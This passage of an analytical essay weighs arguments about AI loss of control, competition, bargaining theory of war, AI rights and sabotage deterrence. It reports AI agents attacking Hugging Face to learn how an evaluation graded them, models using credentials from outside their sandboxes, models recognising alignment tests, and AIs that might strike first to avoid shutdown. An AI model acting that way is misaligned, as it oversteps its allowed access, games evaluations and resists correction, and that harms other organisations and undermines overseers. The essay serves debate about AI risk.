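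Yampolskiy also worries that a superintelligence would have to stay safe forever, so even a tiny chance of failure each year would eventually result in a failure. As with the yearly chance of creating advanced AI, that doesn't follow if the chance shrinks fast enough, which it might if people learn from minor failures.

### Competition between AI systems

Even if AIs did not generally seek power, competition might favour any that did. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution by natural selection needs only variation, some way for later generations to resemble earlier ones, and differences in how fast the variants spread. AI meets all three conditions because many companies build different systems, developers copy what worked, and customers choose the systems that bring the best results.

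Hendrycks expects selfish systems to do well in this contest, meaning systems that spread their own kind at the expense of humans, whether or not they have feelings about it. An AI that bends rules or makes itself difficult to replace may earn more for its owner than one that asks permission. Suppose such systems start as 1% of all AI agents and multiply 10% faster than the rest in each round of copying. After 49 rounds they would be in the majority, even though nobody had set out to build an AI that humans couldn't control.

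But the result depends on who does the selecting. People bred dogs from wolves by favouring the animals that got on with them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls for companies to be liable for what their AI agents do. If fines and lost customers made rule-bending agents multiply 10% more slowly than the rest, their share of all agents would shrink instead.

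However, a dog breeder can tell when a dog bites, whereas people who select AI systems by their visible behaviour may end up with systems that only look well behaved. Liability will therefore work only as well as people can detect harm. Competition between countries weakens it further, because a country may tolerate risky AI if it fears falling behind. Hendrycks identifies a strong pressure that could defeat good intentions, but he also proposes ways to resist it, including limits on what AI may do and institutions that reward cooperation. If those could work, loss of control is not inevitable.

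### Losing influence without a revolt

Humans could also lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it with their wages, which they earn because employers need their work.

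If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies would depend less on people. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, and strikes would achieve little. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less need to please its citizens. People could still vote, but wealthy AI companies could influence the laws and the news, and each change would make the next one harder to resist. Firms and students might even stop investing in human skills before AI could replace those skills, because they expected it to.

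Humans could lose control of AI without anyone wanting it. A manager who insists on reviewing every decision loses business to one who lets AI decide at once, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for an AI. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks the unreliability of today's AI agents protects people from a sudden takeover for now. But most ways of making the agents reliable involve reorganizing human work around them, much as Waymo started its driverless taxis in suburban Phoenix, where the streets were new and the weather sunny. Skorburg worries more about this reorganization than about an AI rebellion.

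Humans could have a smaller share of influence and still keep control. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes a relative form of disempowerment, in which people may be rich but steer less and less of the economy, from an absolute form, in which they can't secure land, energy or food. In the relative form, a government might still be able to shut down a harmful AI system. Humans would lose control altogether only if their influence kept falling until no government could or would intervene, and nobody could reverse the trend before then.

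Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds loss of control unlikely because such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out how people respond to make them better. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so they may not follow the same path as the United States.

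These are good objections to the idea of a smooth and uniform decline, but they don't show that people would win. The weavers' revolt was short-lived, and the looms stayed. *Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a reason to expect resistance to weaken over time, since workers nobody needs can't threaten to stop working. Much therefore depends on whether people act while they still have leverage. Jedlička's alternative isn't peaceful either, because he thinks the changes could set people who depend on the AI industry against people who have lost their livelihoods to it.

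### Evidence from current models

In 2026, several AI systems broke into computers. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this happened because OpenAI hadn't taken known precautions that would have prevented it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the test to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the cases. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious. These incidents show that AI can do harm when people make mistakes, but a correct set-up would have prevented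 all four.

Misbehaviour also varies a great deal between models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A company can therefore make a newer and more capable model behave much better than an older one, at least in tests. This is evidence against the view that AI must become more disobedient as it becomes more capable.

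Some of the improvement may not be real, because models increasingly recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that behaves well in such a test may behave well generally, or only when it suspects it is being tested.

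Anthropic has raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models whose goals or behaviour differ from what their developers intended. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from such models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating for high-stakes misalignment rose to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

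Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence of gaps in the company's case than of how the models would behave.

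The reason for the low risk rating matters more than the rating itself. Weak models are safe because they are unable to escape human control, which doesn't show whether they would try if they could. This protection disappears as models get stronger, so it may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

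More testing would help only up to a point. If a model passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.1% in similar situations. But a real opportunity to take control of the world differs from any test, and researchers can't safely create one to see what happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether stronger systems would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

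evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, combines both views. The essay calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. That is a consistent position, and so is the opposite one, that current models misbehave but that later ones will be safe because developers fix the causes. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort from the fact that the rogue agents of 2026 attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm. The early warning is useful if companies act on it, but nobody can be sure that every later failure will be as easy to notice.

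### Which humans?

Even if all these problems were solved and advanced AI did exactly what its authorised users told it to do, somebody would still have to decide who those users are. If the only authorised user were a president or a chief executive, control would be concentrated in that one person.

Some measures that make humans less likely to lose control of advanced AI also make it easier for a few people to control it. A government might restrict advanced AI to one secure laboratory, where a small team could watch it closely. Fewer copies would exist outside the laboratory and fewer companies would be tempted to neglect safety, but whoever ran the laboratory would have a tool that nobody else could match. Spreading the technology among many owners would reduce that danger but also bring back the competition that Hendrycks fears.

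The design of the AI itself involves a similar tension. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an AI could likewise refuse to help with a coup. But a system that can refuse orders is partly outside its operator's control, and it might refuse at the wrong time. Developers could require several people or institutions to approve the most dangerous orders, so that no single person could give them and the AI wouldn't have to decide alone. This works only if the approvers are independent of one another, and a leader who appoints all of them can get around it.

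The economic changes described in *Gradual Disempowerment* make it more important who controls AI, because people who are no longer needed as workers or soldiers have fewer ways to correct a bad choice later. Rival groups therefore have a strong reason to settle the question in their favour before advanced AI arrives. People could fight over control even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, since they would still disagree about who should give the orders.

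## If control is contested, must there be conflict?

A struggle over control doesn't have to become violent. Companies compete for customers, politicians for votes and divorcing couples for the house, nearly always without violence. States can also buy and sell what they might have fought over, as when Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867. Premise 3 therefore needs a reason why a struggle over advanced AI would turn violent when most struggles don't. The theory of war offers some possible reasons, which apply both to people fighting each other over AI and to people fighting AI.

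### The cost of fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides sometimes fight. War always destroys something, so both would gain by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose humans and a group of AI systems both want control of the world's computing power, which has a total value of 1. Humans would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner would take everything. War would also reduce the payoff for humans by 0.1 and for the AI side by 0.15. Fighting is then worth, on average, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to humans and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to the AI side. Both sides therefore do better than war under any split that gives humans more than 0.5 and leaves the AI side more than 0.25, which means a human share between 0.5 and 0.75.

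In general, if humans would win with probability *p*, and war would cost them *c*<sub>H</sub> and the AI side *c*<sub>A</sub>, the bargaining range runs from

*p* − *c*<sub>H</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>.

The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting would cause losses. A weaker side gets a worse deal but can still avoid war. If humans had only a 0.3 chance of winning, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.45.

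This result depends on three assumptions: each side has a true probability of winning, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide whatever they disagree about. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because the sides can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or take turns. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts.

AI might break the second assumption. An AI that valued only total control would reject a 40% share and fight for a 40% chance of everything. In principle, a lottery that gave it total control with probability 0.3 would still be better for both sides than war. But it's hard to believe that humans would hand over the world after losing the lottery.

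Apart from disputes over something that can't be divided, Fearon finds two ways in which rational opponents can miss a deal that both would prefer. They may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a promise. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

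### When both sides expect to win

In the example, both sides agreed that humans had a 60% chance of winning. Suppose instead that humans put their chance at 80%, while the AI side puts its own at 60%. Humans now expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war and won't accept less. The AI side expects 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 and won't leave humans more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both.

A smaller disagreement would still leave room for a deal. If humans put their chance of winning at 70% and the AI side put its own at 45%, both sides would still accept any split that gave humans between 60% and 70%. The two chances add up to 115%, and the excess of 15 points is less than the 25 points the two sides would together lose by fighting. War becomes likely when the excess is larger than those combined losses.

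Talking should help, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and may also have a reason to hide it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan knew more about both armies but couldn't use that knowledge to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

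People can reduce this danger by finding ways to show strength without revealing how to defeat it. Outside inspection may do this better than diplomacy, because an inspector can confirm a claim without publishing the details.

### When one side is growing stronger

A shift in power can also prevent a settlement, even if both sides always agree about the odds. Suppose the same computing power is at stake in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps all of it for both years. Humans have a 60% chance of winning in the first year but would have only a 10% chance in the second, because AI is improving. The losses from war are the same as before.

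If humans fight now, they can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If they wait, a war next year would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so the AI side could then demand everything and humans could do no better by fighting. The most the AI side can offer to keep the peace is everything this year, which is worth 1, less than humans can expect from fighting now.

| | Worth to humans | Worth to the AI side |
|---|---|---|
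| War this year | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| Humans get everything this year, the AI side everything next year | 1 | 1 |
| Humans get 0.6 in both years | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Both sides would prefer the last row to war. But next year the AI side will be able to demand more than 0.4, and nobody can force it to keep its word. This commitment problem can cause a preventive war, in which a side attacks because its position is getting worse. Fearon points out that this side may fight even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

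With these numbers, the shift gives humans a reason to attack only if it lowers their chance of winning next year below 20%. At 40%, they would get at least 0.3 next year, so an offer of more than 0.8 this year would satisfy them. A stronger guarantee would also help. If humans could be sure of getting at least 0.2 next year, the AI side could keep the peace by giving them nearly everything this year.

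The growing side can also keep the peace by giving up some of its new strength. In an old practice of European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well, and Fearon interprets this as an example. The equivalent for advanced AI would be a limit on how fast it improves or how much computing power it controls.

A large advantage from surprise has a similar effect. Suppose humans would win with probability 0.75 if they attacked first, but only 0.45 if the AI side did. A surprise attack would then be worth 0.65 to humans and 0.4 to the AI side, so no division could keep both from attacking. The remedy is to make surprise less useful, for example by building backup systems that would survive a first attack.

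A shift in power creates a serious danger of war, but war is far from guaranteed. There is some historical evidence that such shifts cause wars, though less than people sometimes suppose. German leaders took great risks in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength, but Fearon doubts that this fear produced the First World War by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the only nuclear weapons in the world, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own.

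### Would a war with AI be especially likely?

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI and concludes that the usual causes of war would be especially strong. The argument concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can predict how others will respond to their actions, and have roughly human-level power.

One objection is that AI systems have no government to lead them into a war. Goldstein replies that they might develop one in stages, first going on strike against their employers and later setting up shared funds, voting systems and police forces. They might also fight without a state, as rebels do in civil wars. Either is possible, but would require a great many AI systems to cooperate against people. If their goals differed as much as people's do, some might side with humans.

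The first cause of war is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Test scores are weak evidence of how an AI would perform in battle. The fighting might take place largely over computer networks, and some of the most feared human weapons, such as germs, wouldn't harm a computer. There would be no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein adds that humans may be too confident, because many think of AI as a tool that could never oppose them.

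Uncertainty alone needn't lead to war, because if both sides know that a war could go either way, both have a reason to avoid it. Fearon notes that weapons that make total defeat more likely can widen the bargaining range for states that care most about survival. The dangerous case is when each side is confident of victory. Goldstein argues that AI and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which would make this more likely. Recent models' tendency to suspect that they are being tested adds to the problem, because a system that behaves differently in tests is harder to measure.

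The second cause is a shift in power. AI becomes more capable as companies use more data and computing power, and it may make sudden jumps or speed up its own improvement. Goldstein considers jumps especially dangerous, because rivals can adjust a settlement step by step when power shifts gradually. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who agreed to let an AI improve itself. Finland faced the same difficulty in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

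The third cause, a lack of focal points, concerns how far a war would go once it started. A focal point is a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. For example, if several people can win a prize by all naming the same positive number without talking, many will say 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars in a similar way, by not crossing obvious lines such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. Each side respects the line because it expects the other to.

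Goldstein thinks that many of these lines would be missing from a war with AI. An army may spare enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might be in human cities. The two sides could then end up in a total war that both would rather avoid. This is a stronger argument that a war would be severe than that one would start. The prospect of a total war might even make both sides more careful, since fighting would do them more harm.

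### How to make a war with AI less likely

Several of Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. People can measure AI capabilities better, study how AI systems reach decisions, and run war games. They can limit how fast AI improves, especially when AI does the improving. They can also separate military AI systems from civilian ones, so that each side has something it can choose not to attack.

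Other proposals are stranger. Humans might give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any war would be about a border. They could publish a list that paired each human city with a computing cluster the AI side would lose if it attacked that city. They could also bring AI systems into democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight one another. That record comes only from human democracies, so it is weak evidence about a democracy of machines.

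Some of these remedies work against others. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to unite against humans. But the same differences would make it hard for them to keep a peace treaty together. A territory would provide a focal point, but it would also strengthen the AI side by giving it a secure base. Better measurement and slower improvement don't have this drawback, and people can begin both before any AI is powerful enough to fight.

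This analysis applies only while neither side is vastly stronger. Goldstein compares a conflict with a far stronger side to humans stepping on anthills, which nobody would call a war. There might still be peace, but only because humans would have to accept what they were given, and that could be very little. In the bargaining model, if humans had a 1% chance of winning and fighting would set the AI side back by only 0.1% of what was at stake, humans could hope for a share of at most 1.1%.

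### Could legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law pushes humans and AI towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the courts and police will back the owner. A capable AI would expect this and have a reason to strike first. Punishments wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

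They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Each cell lists the human payoff first.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 by leaving each other alone.

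In one version of the game, a right not to be deleted gives an extra 1,500 to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it, which is enough to make obeying better than rebelling. But this result depends on the payoffs. If the reward for attacking a peaceful opponent is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can keep the peace, because the AI needs at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since it costs them money.

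Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

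There is decent evidence that trade encourages peace among people. In India, cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the proposal, but humans and AI would differ far more in power and needs than these groups did.

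The game also has weaknesses. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But that isn't always true, because if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000 points. The comparison also treats the reward for attacking as a one-time gain, though a victorious AI that owned all the world's computers could go on using them. If it gained 4 points in the time that a trade would have given it 3, trade would never catch up.

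Even if trade is valuable enough, the new game is an assurance game, like the one between two states that both fear superintelligence. Each side will still attack if it expects the other to attack, so rights can make peace possible but not certain. Trade would also make AI systems richer, and perhaps more powerful, which could bring back the fear of a shift in power.

The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last longer than many expect, even if AI becomes better at every task. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Humans might likewise do the jobs that AI would lose least by leaving to them. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on. If an AI could get more from the land and energy that people use than from their work, it would have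 a reason to take those resources.

### Who needs whom?

Small changes to the first game can alter its result without any new rights. Suppose an AI that attacked would soon lose its power stations and spare parts because nobody would be left to maintain them. Its reward for attacking peaceful humans might fall from 5,000 to 2,500, so it would prefer peace to a one-sided attack. But this wouldn't prevent war, because humans would still get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI. They would therefore attack, and an AI that expected this would attack too.

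Suppose that humans also depend on AI, because it runs their hospitals and supply chains, and that their reward for a one-sided attack falls to 2,500 as well. Each side then prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. The prospects for peace improve as the two sides need each other more. But robots that can repair power stations would end the AI side's dependence and bring back the temptation to attack. People can influence this by deciding which physical systems to automate, though competition will make it hard to hold back.

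It also matters which humans make the decisions. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit of replacing it with a better one, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. A company might therefore take a risk that humanity as a whole would refuse. Governments can change this by making companies pay for the harm they risk, or by requiring outside approval before a company does anything likely to provoke a dangerous system.

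### Rivals that leave each other alone

All these games offer only a few choices, but in nature and business, rivals with different goals often find other arrangements. Some help each other. Certain large fish let small "cleaner" fish swim into their mouths to eat debris off their teeth, an example Salib and Goldstein also use. Humans could kill many bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Other rivals avoid each other. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish usually swims away, and a company may look for new customers rather than try to destroy a competitor. Indifference is probably the most common relationship; most people, for example, never think about plankton.

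An optimist can argue that greater ability doesn't favour violence over these alternatives. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to find other sources of energy or to make itself useful. Even a weak enemy can do a lot of damage when it is desperate, so the AI may lose less by avoiding humanity than by trying to destroy it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that different goals must lead to a fight, but it doesn't show that a fight is improbable. The number of peaceful relationships in nature is weak evidence about the one between humans and AI. Most species have no reason to worry about each other, whereas humans and AI would use the same electricity, land and chips, and humans might try to switch the AI off. Greater ability may also reduce the AI side's losses from fighting. If its cost of war in the first example fell from 0.15 to 0.01, the bargaining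 range would shrink from 0.5–0.75 to 0.5–0.61, and a smaller disagreement about the odds would be enough to cause a war.

Indifference can also be deadly. Farmers who clear a rainforest aren't at war with its beetles, but the beetles die anyway. If AI treated humans the same way, there would be no war, so premise 3 would be false, but humanity could still be ruined. Conflict or harm of this kind is most likely when AI needs something humans can't spare. People can reduce the danger by limiting how much land and energy AI systems may claim, as long as people can still enforce those limits.

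### Builders against opponents

People could also go to war over whether to build advanced AI at all. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts that such a war will kill billions of people later this century. He expects humanity to split over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines vastly more intelligent than any person. "Cosmists" would regard building them as a great or even religious purpose, while "Terrans" would think the machines might exterminate humanity and be willing to kill to stop them from being built.

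The bargaining model shows how conflict could happen. The Terrans would have to act before the machines existed, because afterwards they would be too weak. The Cosmists would know this and might attack first. Compromise would also be hard, since a superintelligence either exists or doesn't.

But the dispute leaves more room for compromise than it may seem, because people can bargain over when to build advanced AI, how capable to make it, who should control it and what proof of safety to require. Fearon's commitment problems arise between states because no authority stands above them to enforce an agreement. Most builders and opponents of AI live under governments, and when both are in the same country, a law can enforce a compromise between them. So far, opponents have mostly used bills, strikes and protests.

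De Garis's war would become more likely if people lost faith in those methods, or if some states banned superintelligence while others raced to build it. Governments can counter that loss of faith by giving opponents a real say while there is still time to stop. A split between states would turn the political dispute into a military conflict.

### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

States might go to war over advanced AI even if none of them objected to it in principle. A country with the only superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, invent new weapons or outgrow every other economy. Its rivals might be willing to let it win the race if it would share the benefits and leave them alone. But once it was that powerful, nobody could punish it for breaking its promises, so its rivals might attack while they still could.

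Suppose a state has 40% of the influence in world affairs and would fall to 5% if its rival gained a decisive advantage. Going to war now would be worth 25% to the state, after accounting for the damage. The state does better to wait unless it thinks the rival has more than about a 43% chance of gaining that advantage. If the war would probably turn nuclear and was worth less than 5%, the state would do better to wait even if it was sure the rival would gain the advantage. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong reason not to start such a war, unless the rival's AI looks likely to make them useless.

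War becomes more likely if one country is clearly about to win, if its victory looks permanent, and if its rivals think they could attack without heavy losses. Governments can influence all three conditions, but none of the methods is simple. Openness about AI progress can calm a rival that fears the worst, or alarm one that didn't know how far behind it was. The leader could offer its rivals a share in controlling the project. It could also train its AI to refuse to help subjugate other countries, but the rivals would need a way to check that it had done so and couldn't retrain the system later. A smaller lead would help too, because a country that is only slightly ahead has less to gain by breaking a promise.

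### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (a technology entrepreneur) propose to prevent a race through the threat of attack, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to try. To limit the danger, the paper recommends that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

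The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, in which each side promised to retaliate if attacked. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a state that threatens sabotage has to act before anything terrible has happened, on its own judgement of how close a rival is to superintelligence. Because AI improves by degrees, rivals may disagree about when a project is close enough to justify sabotage. A state that acts too early starts a conflict over an ordinary product, while one that waits too long may find that the project has already succeeded.

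Sabotage may also fail to stop the work. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq carried on in secret. An AI project could become even harder to find, because it will need fewer chips as algorithms improve, and a government could spread the chips among several ordinary buildings. The country under attack might also retaliate, and a cyberattack could escalate into a war.

The proposal still has some merit. It gives the leading country a reason to accept limits, since a project that others will wreck isn't worth much. Sabotaging a training run is also far less destructive than invading a country. The threat is most likely to keep the peace if rivals can see each other's projects, agree on what would justify an attack, and believe the victim wouldn't retaliate on a larger scale. Governments can improve the first two by exchanging information and negotiating a clear limit. But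 governments that can do that have much of what they need for an agreement with inspectors, and such an agreement would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

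## If it were inevitable, what should anyone do?

People who believe advanced AI is inevitable draw different conclusions about what to do. Some give up opposing it, some prepare for it, and some decide they may as well help build it. Even if they are right that it will come, what they should do still depends on what their actions can change.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers argued over whether fate makes action pointless. In *De Fato*, Cicero describes what the Greeks called the *argos logos*, or lazy argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't help. One or the other is fated, so you needn't call a doctor. Cicero adds that the argument works equally well without fate, if it has always been true that you would recover.

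The same reasoning would make work on AI safety pointless, because advanced AI would turn out well or badly whether or not anyone studied how to control it.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that some events are fated only together with others. If Laius was fated to father Oedipus, he was also fated to sleep with a woman. A sick person may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, gives the example of someone fated to recover from a venomous snakebite by going to hospital. It can still be true that this person would have died if they had stayed at home. The idle argument fails because "this will happen" does not mean "this will happen whatever I do".

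Chrysippus's reply applies to most claims that AI is inevitable. If advanced AI is bound to come as long as research continues, it will come because engineers build it, just as Oedipus was born because Laius slept with Jocasta. If it turns out well, that will probably be because people worked to make it safe.

Chrysippus did allow an exception for "simple" fates, such as Socrates dying on a certain day whatever he does. Anyone who thinks advanced AI would arrive even if everyone tried to stop it is treating its arrival as a simple fate. Trying to prevent it forever would then be as futile as trying to live forever. But people who know they must die still go to the doctor, because they care when and how they die. Nobody can prevent Japan's next large earthquake either, but engineers can design buildings to survive it.

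The philosopher Carneades thought Chrysippus's reply too hasty. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, and since some things plainly are, fate can't govern everything. This is an objection to believing in fate, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound, because a patient who decides to call the doctor still gets the medicine even if that decision had earlier causes.

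Being sure that advanced AI is coming is a reason to prepare more. Suppose preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 60% if advanced AI arrived. Preparation would then raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if advanced AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and by 20 points if it were certain to arrive.

### "Someone else will do it"

Barnett and colleagues treat inevitability as a reason to act rather than give up. In their view, people can only choose between speeding up full automation and leaving it to someone else. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

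An engineer has choices other than joining Mechanize, such as working on safety, building AI that assists workers, or campaigning for a law. If others would build the same technology just as quickly, bringing its benefits sooner is not a reason to join. If joining would speed up the technology, staying out would delay it, and the engineer has to consider whether a delay would be good.

Drago similarly complains that people who truly believe something is inevitable don't need to do anything to bring it about. Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and John Calvin preached although he thought God had already decided whom to save. This complaint has the same flaw as the idle argument. Marx could have answered that pamphlets were part of how the revolution would come about. Mechanize can likewise believe that automation is inevitable and still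 recruit people to speed it up, but it can't then tell them that their choice makes no difference.

Replaceability is the claim that if one person declines to do something, someone else will do it anyway. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same.

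Few people would accept a torturer's excuse that his act made no difference, but the excuse is hard to refute for those who judge acts by their consequences. As Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, condemns an act only if it makes a difference. In some cases, many acts together do great harm although no single act seems to make a difference.

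Glover's main answer is that the scientist has overlooked some of the consequences:

- The scientist could do useful research instead. The other candidates probably care less about being useful, so society would lose more by having the scientist make weapons.
- A refusal on principle may influence colleagues, and the person who refuses can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.
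- Someone who takes the job but secretly plans to work slowly has to deceive people for years, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

The first of these can be a large loss. MacAskill (2013) notes in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that a career typically takes up more than 80,000 hours. But Glover concedes that such considerations don't always settle the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job.

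Glover also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice affects the next person's. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. If a few respected researchers left an AI company over safety, others might find it easier to leave, so one departure could matter far more than the loss of that researcher's work.

### How good is the substitute?

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway holds fully only if a substitute is certain to step in and would work just as fast and as carefully. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of replacing an engineer who turns down a job, and the substitute would get 80% as much done. On average, the company then recovers 72% of the engineer's work and loses 28%. If its chance of finding a substitute were only 50%, it would lose 60%.

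When one person doesn't make a discovery, someone else may make it soon after or only decades later. A rival of Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day he did, but it took 35 years for other scientists to repeat Gregor Mendel's discoveries about heredity. A delay of a few months would matter little for most inventions, but it could matter a great deal for advanced AI if researchers used the time to find a dangerous fault.

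Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing one person with one replacement is too simple, because each replacement leaves another job to fill. Suppose an engineer turns down a job at one AI company, which then hires someone from a second, which hires someone from a third. If the third company can't find anyone, the AI industry has one engineer fewer, even though the first company filled its vacancy at once. If the third company hires someone who would otherwise have worked on hospital software, hospital software loses an engineer instead.

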